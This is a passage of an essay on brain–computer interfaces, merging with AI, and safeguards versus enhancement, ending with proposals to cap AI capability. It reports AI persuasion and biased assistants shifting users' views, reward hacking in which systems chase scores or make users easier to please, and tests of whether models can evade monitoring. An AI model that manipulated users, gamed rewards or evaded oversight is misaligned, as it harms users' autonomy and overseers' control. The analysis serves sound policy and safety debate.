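Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and other investors in January 2026. The company's hiring page says it wants to "bridge biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) explains the investment by saying that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent".

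Merge Labs hopes to avoid inserting electrodes into brain tissue. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes a plan to put proteins into neurons that would make their activity visible to ultrasound, which reaches centimetres into the brain while electrodes reach millimetres. Most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a form usable in a medical device. The proteins would probably need a gene therapy, and no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expects the work to take many years.

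Bashkansky, who joined the start-up Conduit in July, writes in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) that the company is building "thought-to-text models, trained on non-invasive neural data". Bashkansky predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to AI systems with their thoughts. Bashkansky imagines a researcher in 2027 wearing a headband while reading results. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns the researcher's vague reactions into instructions and sends them to an AI agent. By 2035 in this scenario, the interface also writes to the brain, and the AI feels like a sixth sense.

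Altman's argument has a gap, because connecting two parties doesn't give them the same goals. Phones already connect people to algorithms, and Altman himself complained that those algorithms pursue what their creators tell them to. Musk compared the AI's relationship with the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to the cortex's relationship with the limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives. The comparison is reassuring only if the AI would serve the person's wants the way the cortex helps satisfy those drives. Such an AI would also be safe to use through a keyboard, while direct access to the brain would make a less faithful AI more dangerous.

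### What the devices do now

Some interfaces read from the brain by recording the activity of neurons, which software uses to predict what the person is trying to do or say. Others write to it by stimulating neurons to change their activity. Most of the recent progress is in reading.

Neuralink's implant records from the motor cortex, which controls movement, through fine threads inserted by a surgical robot. More than 30 people have taken part in its early studies. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let the company begin a pivotal trial in people severely paralysed by the nerve disease ALS. A pivotal trial is the stage before a company can ask to sell a device.

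Engineers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. One bit is the information in a yes/no choice, so ten bits a second is like picking one option out of about a thousand every second. Able-bodied people typically manage 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, and one Neuralink participant passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Other participants typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining the movement of ten fingers that stood for ten letters (Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026)). The Neuralink results are the company's own figures for its best users.

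Other implants decode attempted speech. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and brain interfaces, describes a 2023 result in which Francis Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute but got 23.8 per cent of the words wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues cut the error rate to about 2.5 per cent for a man with ALS, who conversed at about 32 words a minute. That is slower than ordinary speech, but it gave a man who couldn't otherwise make himself understood much more control over his life.

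Reading the brain from outside the skull is much harder. Meta's Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences while people type them. *Myovox* (2026), a paper on reading speech from facial muscles, reports results for two versions of Brain2Qwerty. The first, with 35 volunteers, got 32 per cent of characters wrong using MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields with a large machine, and 67 per cent wrong using EEG, which needs only electrodes on the scalp. The second trained on about 22,000 sentences from nine people and got 39 per cent of words wrong with MEG. Conduit won't say what hardware it uses, but a headband is closer to EEG than to MEG.

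Decoding typing is also easier than decoding thought, because the typists' fingers were moving. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets a standard test for decoding words, notes that patients who can't move their fingers have no clear way to use such a system. The system does read brain activity and not just the rhythm of the keystrokes. When researchers replaced the recordings with artificial signals that kept the same time structure, character accuracy fell from 34.9 to 6.8 per cent, close to chance (*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026)). On a different task, ranking candidate words, *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) put the right word in the top ten about 64 per cent of the time, which is well short of decoding thought.

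Devices that write to the brain can ease tremors in Parkinson's disease, interrupt epileptic seizures and give the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch. None of them can convey a fact or an argument. Neuralink received a patent in November 2026 for a more ambitious design, though a patent doesn't show that a design works. Surgeons would lay lab-grown neurons on the cortex and stimulate them with light once they had grown into the brain (Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026)).

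### The bandwidth argument

Musk said in 2018 that "we have a bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow a way to communicate with computers. Bandwidth is how much information a channel can carry each second. Social Capital, an investment firm, says the brain receives about a billion bits a second but expresses only about ten. In a launch post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Merge Labs says it wants to raise the bandwidth of interfaces "by several orders of magnitude", each of which is a factor of ten.

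Zheng and Meister (2024) use the same two numbers in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* to reach almost the opposite conclusion. They count only information that affects the task. For a typist, that excludes how hard they strike the keys, because it doesn't change the text. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

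| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising strings of 0s and 1s | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Following a talk in English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Zheng and Meister test whether slow fingers are the problem by looking at competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. If slow fingers were the problem, people would take in information much faster than they could act on it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, and made the moves in slightly more time, so taking in the information was not much faster than acting on it.

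The numbers in the table differ by up to a factor of nine, so "ten bits" is a rough figure. They also leave out unconscious processes such as walking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that including unconscious processes could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025)). This matters less for merging, since people don't need to communicate processes like keeping their balance to an AI system.

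A better objection is that all the measurements come from people using their bodies, and people might think faster than their bodies can express. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that this is an open question but doubts that the gains from bypassing the body would be large. More electrodes make it easier to tell what a person intends, but they don't make the person form the next intention any sooner. Jiang gives the example of a skilled Rubik's cube solver, who makes only a few real decisions a second while practised movements take care of the rest.

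People who build implants can accept the estimate that a person makes only about ten bits' worth of choices a second and still want more bandwidth. Matt Angle, the head of the implant company Paradromics, argues that decoding a little information can require much more data, just as a speed camera needs a detailed picture to read the few characters on a number plate (Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*). He also argues that experience matters as well as decisions, because telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. Both points are good reasons to build better implants for people who have lost movement or sight, but neither shows that implants would make healthy people think faster. Paradromics reports that its device carried over 200 bits a second in pre-clinical tests, but a person choosing at ten bits a second would use little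 of that capacity.

For example, suppose the councillor spends an hour with an AI system on the library vote, with 5 minutes of typing, 15 of reading and 40 of thinking. An interface that made the typing and reading instant would cut the hour to 40 minutes, so he would work 1.5 times as fast. More bandwidth would not make him any faster. If the AI system could do the whole analysis in one minute, he would still take 40 times as long.

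More bandwidth could even make persuasion harder to resist. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could easily read the AI's claims but couldn't weigh them, and a faster channel would have given them more claims without more time to think.

### Cyborg horses and drivers

Some supporters of merging are concerned about societies as well as individuals. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, finds it hard to imagine people keeping a collective grasp on the world without technological breakthroughs, including an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" (*Humanity's Next Leap*, Hyperdimensional).

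Yudkowsky and Soares want to make some people much smarter, but they think the plan to merge with AI is hopeless. In "Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?", from *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine engineers in 1908 trying to build a cyborg horse that could compete with the Ford Model T. Such a horse is possible in principle, but it is far harder to build than a car, so it would have arrived much too late even if the engineers had started twenty years before the first mass-market car.

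They add that screens and eyes already put information from the internet into people's heads. To do better than reading, an interface would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and neuroscientists are far from understanding how the brain stores those. If scientists began to work this out, AI developers might be able to use the discovery first. Even a person who could download experiences and control ten computers by thought would lose to an AI system that did the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

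This is convincing as an argument about competition. But supporters of merging can reply that they want to control AI rather than compete with it, and that people can control machines much faster than themselves, as drivers do with cars.

The reply is good, but it makes the interface less important. A driver needs to see the road, have working brakes, and travel slowly enough to react. Similarly, a person directing an AI system needs to understand roughly what it is doing and be able to stop it. If the system makes thousands of decisions for each one the person makes, a brain implant won't change that ratio much. The person would set the goal and the system would decide how to reach it, which is already possible with a keyboard.

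### Decoded or suggested

Any merged system would also have to infer what a person means from brain signals that are often weak. Language models help by filling in what the signals leave out. Bashkansky compares this to satellite navigation in a city, where the signal alone can't place a car exactly, but a map and a planned route help locate it. Conduit's equivalent of the map is a language model's predictions of the kinds of things the person might say.

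The system risks being least accurate when a person departs from their habits. Suppose the nurse's assistant could read her thoughts, and one evening she wonders whether to stay on her ward after all. The signal alone favours this thought 3 to 1 over a question about better-paid jobs. But after a year of conversations about money, the language model starts by treating the question about jobs as nine times as likely. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 3 for the question about jobs, and the system sends that one with 75 per cent confidence. If the signal were ten times as strong, the odds would be 30 to 9 in favour of her actual thought. Better recording therefore protects a person's control, apart from any gain in speed.

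Brain2Qwerty's second version gives some evidence of a similar problem. Adding a language model reduced the share of wrong words but raised the share of wrong characters from 28 to 31 per cent, probably because the model replaced garbled words with real ones that were sometimes quite different from what the person had typed. Readers are less likely to notice these errors than garbled words, because a real word looks like something the person meant.

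Even a correct reading may not be what someone wants to say. Jiang points out that the brain prepares words that a person then rejects, and that a decoder might detect a preference before the person is willing to express it. For a decoded state to count as someone's own expression, they have to select, recognise and authorise it. This takes time, and the more an interface reads, the more they have to confirm. People who regretted sending chatbot-written messages to their partners still had to press a button to send them. In Bashkansky's imagined morning, the researcher has switched on automatic sending, which saves time by removing that authorisation.

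Pressing a button is also weak protection if the wording is persuasive. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote with a biased assistant tended to adopt its opinion, mostly without noticing. Someone shown a polished version of a half-formed thought may well agree that it was what they were thinking.

A clear signal from the user helps keep the decision about when the software listens in the user's hands. In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers built a prototype that let a participant think of saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and have an AI agent carry it out (Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*). The company tried this with one person and has published no accuracy figures, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). During the same visit, the engineers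 built a feature that automatically detects when he is trying to speak. This is a great help to someone who can't press a button, but it moves the decision about when to start listening from the user to the software.

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* also proposes regulating where in the brain a commercial device may read. Today's best speech implants read the motor areas, which send commands to the muscles, so a person has to try to speak before the device picks anything up. Activity linked to memories, preferences and stray thoughts is mostly elsewhere. A rule that kept devices to the motor areas unless the user specifically agreed to more would do little harm to paralysed patients. Without that agreement, it would rule out much of what Conduit hopes to do, because Conduit aims to pick up thoughts that people aren't trying to express.

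### Who controls the device

Neuralink's participants have recorded more than 50,000 hours of brain activity, which the company uses to train its decoding models (The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*). In one experiment, Neuralink moved a model from one participant to another, keeping 99 per cent of its parameters unchanged, and the model outperformed the second person's existing decoder. This should give new users better control from the start, but it also means that how a device interprets a user's intentions depends partly on other people's brain data and the company's training choices.

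A user can't easily check an update to such a system. If a new version slightly favoured certain words or products, the user would probably blame their own concentration. Systems that keep learning after surgery can also drift from the behaviour doctors approved. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* suggests keeping every earlier version so that doctors can go back to one that worked, and processing the raw signals inside the device so that only finished commands leave it. The laws on neural data in Chile and some American states cover who may keep the recordings much more fully than who may change the decoder.

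Giving up an implant is also harder than giving up a chatbot. It may require surgery, and someone who speaks through the device would lose that ability. The company can also stop supporting an implant before the user is ready to give it up. When Second Sight, an American firm whose implants gave blind people some artificial vision, ran into financial trouble, it left hundreds of them with unsupported hardware in their eyes. Whether users can leave an implanted AI adviser without too much hardship therefore depends on guarantees of long-term support and on other companies being able to take over the device.

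### What writing to the brain would allow

Uploading skills runs into the same difficulty as raising bandwidth. In Jiang's example, copying a pianist's brain activity into a beginner would fail because the pattern fits the pianist's own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to write into the brain.

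Moods are much easier to change than beliefs, and changing a mood can be enough to change a decision. Some deep brain stimulators already adjust themselves to the patient's brain activity, and researchers are testing this approach for depression. Doctors supervise these devices, and patients badly need them. But a company that controlled a similar device in healthy people could make them slightly calmer whenever they were considering a purchase, without giving them any argument to examine. A hacker could also manipulate people's moods this way, as could an army that wanted its soldiers less afraid.

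In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, the security scholar Lukasz Kamienski calls a milder version "cognitive autocorrect". Autocorrect sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices, and a device that detects stress and stimulates the brain to reduce it could similarly alter a soldier's judgment. The soldier may have agreed to the device but can't follow what it does from moment to moment, whereas people can usually feel caffeine changing how they think.

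Writing to the brain would make authenticity especially hard to establish. The nurse can reread a year of conversations and see how often the assistant mentioned money. But in Bashkansky's picture of 2035, people get "flashes of intuition" from the AI. Nothing in such a flash would show whether it came from her or the AI, and she could learn almost nothing from a log of electrical pulses. Anyone who builds such a device should at least make its contributions feel different from the user's own thoughts, even though the appeal of merging is that they wouldn't.

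### Whether the merged person is still you

The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in her 2019 book *Artificial You* that people who merge with AI might not survive it. Many enthusiasts think a person is a pattern of information, which could continue on different hardware, as a program can. Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied. If a machine ran an exact copy of your pattern while you sat beside it, you would still be the person sitting there, so having your pattern can't be enough to make something you. And if the pattern does matter, a large enough enhancement might change it so much that the original person no longer exists.

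The concern that someone would no longer be the same person is a serious objection to replacing parts of the brain with machinery. It has little force against an implant that moves a cursor, which leaves memories and character as they were. Deep brain stimulators fall between these cases, and Kamienski notes that some patients who have them report feeling "like a machine" or an "electric doll". These patients are surely still themselves, but they have lost part of the sense that their actions are their own. That loss is at least noticeable. A device that changed someone's judgment while leaving them feeling normal would threaten their control more, and could do so long before anyone had reason to doubt that they were the same person.

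### Whether using AI already enhances people

If a close enough partnership counts as merging, people who use chatbots all day may have begun to merge with AI without any implant. Whether this enhances them depends on whether it improves the people themselves or only their results. *AI as IA* illustrates the difference with a calculator, which does the arithmetic for its users without making them better at it. The paper uses "intellectual augmentation" for both kinds of improvement and reserves "enhancement" for those that alter how a person functions or give them a new capability.

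In March 2016 a DeepMind employee sat opposite Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and placed the stones where the company's program AlphaGo told him to. AlphaGo won four of the five games. Philosophers have asked whether the program enhanced the employee. On one view, he and the program together became a formidable player, much as the extended mind thesis would count a man with memory loss and the notebook he relies on as one mind. But the employee could not have explained most of the moves or noticed a bad one, and without the program he would have been the same player as before.

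The same pattern appeared in Bastani and colleagues' trial, where pupils with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice but learned less. A chatbot that questioned people and made them find the flaws in their own reasoning might enhance their abilities as well as their results, although the version in the trial that gave hints produced no lasting gain.

People often want only better results. *AI as IA* describes Theodore, who wants to invest his savings well but has no interest in learning how. He loses little by leaving it to a good adviser, human or artificial. It would be different if he deferred to an AI system on every serious moral choice and could only repeat its reasons when asked to justify himself. The paper considers the reply that the system has become part of his mind, so its moral reasoning is his own, but favors advisers that make him think or that he can overrule after weighing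 their reasons.

A brain implant counts as an enhancement by the paper's definition, because controlling a computer by thought is a new capability, but that doesn't mean it improves judgment. If an AI system connected to the councillor's brain left the same survey out of its brief, he would vote the same way for the same reasons. He would just get the brief sooner and find the system harder to put away.

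## Comparing safeguards with enhancement

Safeguards such as laws and better-designed assistants leave people's abilities as they are, while enhancement is meant to raise them through drugs, genetic changes or implants. The better approach for preserving people's control over their thinking depends on how much ability that control requires. On one view, people must reason nearly as well as the AI systems that advise them. On the other, it's enough that they have competence, authenticity, freedom from manipulation, real alternatives, and the ability to disagree and withdraw.

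### Whether people must keep up with AI

The first argument for enhancing people to match AI is that people who can't evaluate a reason have to take it on trust. As AI systems improve, more of their reasons may be too complex for people to evaluate. A surgeon can usually explain an operation to a patient because the two think in much the same way. An AI system might recommend the operation because of a pattern across millions of medical records that can't be explained briefly. Any explanation simple enough for the patient would leave out what makes the advice right, so the patient would be judging a different argument from the one the system relied on.

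The people who run the safeguards face the same problem, since they have to recognise manipulation to stop it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

On this view, safeguards are only temporary, and the lasting solution is to make people much more capable. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) suggests how hard that would be. In Kitamura's model, AI's ability grows exponentially and passes that of the unaided brain. A brain–computer interface can add as much machine capacity as engineers can build, but Kitamura assumes that the thinking that determines whether a person has really consented must happen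 in that person's brain. The brain can exchange only so much information with the machine, so the capacity for real consent is limited, however good the machine is.

To get past the ceiling, Kitamura proposes adding organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Larger organoids carry a greater risk of changing who the person is, so Kitamura would combine small ones with an interface. Nobody has enhanced a healthy person this way, and the model is based on the assumption that engineers could add as much tissue as they liked.

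Exponential growth in AI's ability would also make the advantage from even large enhancements temporary. If AI's ability doubled every year, doubling everyone's ability would delay AI overtaking them by one year, and a 10 per cent rise would delay it by about seven weeks. People would need new enhancements indefinitely to keep up. In practice, then, the belief that people must match AI is a stronger reason to limit AI than to enhance people.

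The opposing argument is that judging advice is often much easier than producing it. Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, however long it took to solve. Patients who could never perform an operation can still ask two surgeons about it and notice if one avoids a question. In a debate experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people usually picked the right answer after two better-informed AI systems argued opposite sides.

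Cognitive ability matters less on questions about a person's own values. An AI system might predict better than a nurse can how she would feel in a better-paid job, and she would be wise to listen. But its intelligence wouldn't entitle it to decide how much pay should count against her loyalty to the ward. Matching the AI's ability wouldn't be enough to protect people either, because even two equally clever lawyers can deceive each other by withholding a document.

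The argument for matching AI is most convincing for questions that have a right answer nobody can check in time, such as whether closing a library will leave more children struggling to read in ten years, or whether a new AI system is safe to release. People already depend on others for most questions like these. Their trust is reasonable when some people understand the subject, have differing interests and can disagree in public. So most people don't need to match AI, but a society needs some people who can check what AI does, with tools if necessary.

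On this view, safeguards come first for most people, and enhancement has the narrower use of helping those who check AI's work. If nobody could check that work even with tools, neither approach would be enough, and the remaining choice would be to stop AI from getting that far ahead.

### What each approach can and can't do

Safeguards can protect more people sooner, but people can also lose them more easily.

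| | Institutional safeguards | Cognitive enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Can stop it at the source, but harm is often hard to prove | Might help people notice it, though no published experiment seems to have tested this with persuasive AI |
| Cognitive surrender | Can make people think before they accept an answer, with mixed results so far | Probably a small effect |
| Loss of skill | Can require practice without AI | Doesn't replace practice |
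| Loss of shared knowledge | Can support human contributions and keep several independent AI systems going | Helps only if abler people go on contributing |
| How soon | Days for a design change, years for a law | Now for drugs, about twenty years for selected embryos |
| How many people | Everyone the law covers or who uses the product | Mostly people who can pay |
| Who controls it | Legislators, regulators and AI companies | Users for drugs, parents for embryos, manufacturers for implants |
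| Can it be undone? | Yes, sometimes too easily | Usually for drugs, with surgery for implants, not for genes |
| What happens when it fails | Many people lose protection at once and may not notice | Some individuals suffer harm, or pay for nothing |

Safeguards have an advantage over enhancement in preventing manipulation because they can change the AI system itself. Hackenburg and colleagues removed an AI system's lead over coached debaters just by limiting the length and speed of its messages. Enhancement leaves the system as it is and relies on people to spot what it is doing. It is little help against cognitive surrender, since many of Shaw and Nave's participants could have found the chatbot's error but saw no reason to look. Enhancement also can't replace practice, because even a clever pupil won't learn algebra if a chatbot does all of it.

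Enhancement could help people add more to shared knowledge, but in Acemoglu and colleagues' model it would have the same diminishing returns as better pooling. Doubling what each person's effort contributes would help only as much as doubling the number of people who pool what they learn. People with good AI advice would also still have less reason to make an effort.

Laws can take years to introduce. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first bans took effect almost four years later. Developers can act much faster, for example by changing the maximum length of a chatbot's replies in a day. Cognitive enhancement drugs are already available, but their benefits are small. Embryo selection would barely change a generation's average cognitive ability.

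The advantage of enhancement over safeguards is that it stays with the person. A rule against hidden sponsorship does not protect someone who downloads an open model from a seller beyond the regulator's reach, or someone whose government wants to mislead its citizens. Someone who reasons better keeps that ability in both cases. Anyone who thinks the main danger comes from the people who write the rules therefore has good reason not to rely on rules alone. But education has the same advantage and reaches far more people than any drug or implant.

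The two approaches also fail in different ways. If an enhancement pill does nothing, its user loses money but reasons as well as before. If a widely used safeguard stops working, everyone who relied on it loses protection at once, and they may have become less careful because of it. A label certifying that an AI assistant is unbiased could do more harm than no label if the regulator stopped checking. Several modest safeguards run by different organisations are therefore safer than one ambitious scheme. Mistakes in gene editing affect fewer people, but they last a lifetime and can pass to the next generation.

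### Danaher on rule by algorithm

In *The threat of algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher compares several of these responses and asks whether public decisions can stay legitimate when courts, legislatures and officials increasingly rely on algorithms. "Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. Danaher models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of rule by experts. It can seem that those who know best what should be done ought to be in charge, even though others could reasonably refuse to accept their rule.

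Danaher applies the argument to algorithms instead of experts. Citizens should be able to take part in public decisions and understand how officials reach them. If algorithms make better decisions in ways nobody can follow, citizens get better results but the decisions lose some of their legitimacy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) treats this as the model case of attempts to justify the common intuition that rule by algorithm would be illegitimate.

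There are already examples of what Danaher worries about. The Stimson Center describes COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and informs some sentencing and parole decisions in the United States. It is proprietary, so defendants can't examine how it works. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged this problem but rejected a challenge to the use of COMPAS.

One response is resistance, which would keep algorithms out of such decisions and give up whatever they do well. The alternative, accommodation, accepts algorithms and looks for ways to keep people involved. Danaher weighs four of these: human review of what algorithms decide, enhancement of people's minds, technology that lets citizens monitor the authorities, and partnerships in which individuals work with algorithms of their own. Danaher concludes that neither resistance nor accommodation is likely to succeed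 without risking much else that people value about making decisions together.

Ten years later, the evidence supports some of this pessimism. Human reviewers often approve an AI system's mistakes, and enhancement can't yet improve people's abilities much. Individual partnerships with algorithms are now widespread, since anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a decision about their benefits and draft an appeal. But people may understand the chatbot no better than the system it is helping them challenge.

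Monitoring by citizens looks better than Danaher expected. In one Florida case, police kept visiting residents whom software had flagged as likely to commit crimes, and charged them with offences such as overgrown grass. According to the Stimson Center, the *Tampa Bay Times* exposed the practice in 2020 and a lawsuit stopped it in 2024. Nobody had to understand the algorithm to see that the police were harassing people, so citizens can contest some decisions without following the reasoning behind them, provided that they can see the results and a court will hear the case. Four years is a long wait, though, and the effects of a biased summary are harder to see than a police visit.

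In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher later argued for changing people rather than their surroundings, at least where morality is concerned. The paper compares two ways technology could make people behave better. External methods use cues and signals to push people towards good behaviour. Internal methods directly change how the brain takes in morally relevant information or acts on it.

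Danaher thinks internal methods are better for the legitimacy of political decisions, for reasons close to those in the earlier paper. People steered by cues can behave well without understanding or taking part in the decision, whereas people whose own moral thinking has improved still decide for themselves. *Internal and External Moral Enhancements* discusses an opposing view, the philosopher Neil Levy's Ethical Parity Principle, which holds that it makes no moral difference in itself whether an enhancement alters a person's biology or the setting in which they choose.

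Danaher's argument would favour enhancement over safeguards if most safeguards worked like cues, and some do. A chatbot that frightens its user out of sending an angry message may produce the right behaviour without making the user think. But a law that makes an assistant disclose its sponsor doesn't push the user towards any conclusion. Internal methods also don't guarantee that people understand what is happening to them. A brain implant that calmed its owner whenever they considered a purchase would be entirely internal, but its influence would be even harder for them to follow than a cue's.

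It matters more whether a method improves a person's reasoning or produces a particular result than whether it is a safeguard or an enhancement. Schaefer's *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* distinguishes the two approaches to reasoning and results. Direct enhancement instils particular ideas, motives or behaviours, while indirect enhancement makes people more reliable at reaching the right ones, without deciding in advance what those are. Schaefer draws on John Stuart Mill to argue that the value of disagreement counts heavily against widespread direct enhancement.

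The distinction between pushing people toward a conclusion and helping them reason also applies outside morality, and to safeguards as well as enhancements. A drug that made every councillor want to close libraries would be objectionable even if closing them were the right policy, and so would a regulation that made every chatbot recommend closing them. A drug that helped councillors concentrate would be fine, as would a rule requiring briefs to list the evidence they leave out.

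### Buterin's plan to defend first and merge later

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants safeguards first and enhancement later. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* recommends speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially ones that don't put a central authority in charge. Some of these defend people against misinformation. On the social network X, for example, volunteers write corrections to misleading posts, and the system shows a correction to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. No official decides what is true, so a government can't easily use the system for propaganda.

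Buterin doesn't expect defences like this to keep people in charge once AI is far ahead of them, because competition rewards whoever takes the slow human out of the process. This has already happened in chess, where a person working with a computer could once beat a computer alone but now adds almost nothing. Buterin fears a comfortable future in which well-meaning machines look after people much as people look after pets. He thinks the most natural way for people to keep real power in a world with superintelligence is eventually to merge with it, beginning with brain–computer interfaces.

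The first half of this plan is sensible even if the second half never happens, because tools that help people find out what is true are useful. Buterin's own argument about competition weakens the case for the second half. A merged person who can make only about ten bits' worth of conscious choices a second would still be much slower than the AI they had merged with. If competition removes slow people from decision-making, it would also favour merged minds that leave more and more to the machine, and a person's feeling of being in charge would be poor evidence that they were.

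To prevent this, somebody would have to restrain the competition itself. In early 2025 Buterin suggested that the world should be able to cut the computing power available to AI by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, to give people time to prepare.

### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

Limits on AI are an institutional safeguard, but like enhancement they address the gap between human and AI abilities, in this case by restricting AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes not building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely and have deliberately chosen to go ahead. In this account, the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, work across almost any subject, and match or exceed the most capable people. A system with only one or two of these properties can still be a powerful tool under human control.

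Aguirre would have governments cap the computation developers use to train and run AI systems, partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had taken care. They could avoid this liability by building weaker or more controllable systems.

The cap on running AI could help preserve cognitive autonomy directly, because a system that can't work much faster than people leaves them more time to think. But limits aimed at superintelligence would do little about existing problems. The AI systems that out-persuaded champion debaters and the chatbot that did Turkish pupils' mathematics for them were not superintelligent.

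Caps on computation may also weaken as developers learn to train more capable models with less of it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people their systems can be. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the systems do. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow", so in principle enhancement could justify more powerful AI.

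One suggested measure of AI capability is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports scores on a logarithmic scale for models tested on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further leaps in ability at around 0.70 to 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

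Those leaps could come soon. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the slower rate, the score would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At the faster rate, it would take less than five months, and an embryo selected today would not yet be born. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data and may not last, but even the slower rate leaves very little time for enhancement.

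Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares Anthropic's own figures and supports common measures, but sees drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. According to Faisal, Kaplan compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had almost identical perplexity scores of about 0.90, although o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity score of 0.876 but scored only 137 on the index. A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

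Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains like these. The omission is especially serious for persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, later training alone made one version of GPT-4o clearly more persuasive than another, and a perplexity limit would not have distinguished them.

Limiting only the first stage of training could even make matters worse. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan warns that it may lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach systems to chase their scores. An assistant would be doing this if it learned to make its users easier to please.

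Kaplan would combine a test of a model's abilities after all training, a test of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. These measures suit Kaplan's main concern, AI that improves itself without human oversight. They would not reveal a system that stayed within human control but was very good at changing people's minds. To protect cognitive autonomy, developers would also need to measure how persuasive a system is and how often its users accept its mistakes, and experiments already provide ways to do both.

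Any limit also needs somebody to enforce it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Amodei's proposal is better on enforcement, because competing companies have every reason to interpret a voluntary limit generously.

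Many people object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slowdown would leave them less to copy, so the United States would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. This is a reasonable answer for a modest slowdown, but much less reassuring for a permanent halt, which would need an international agreement.

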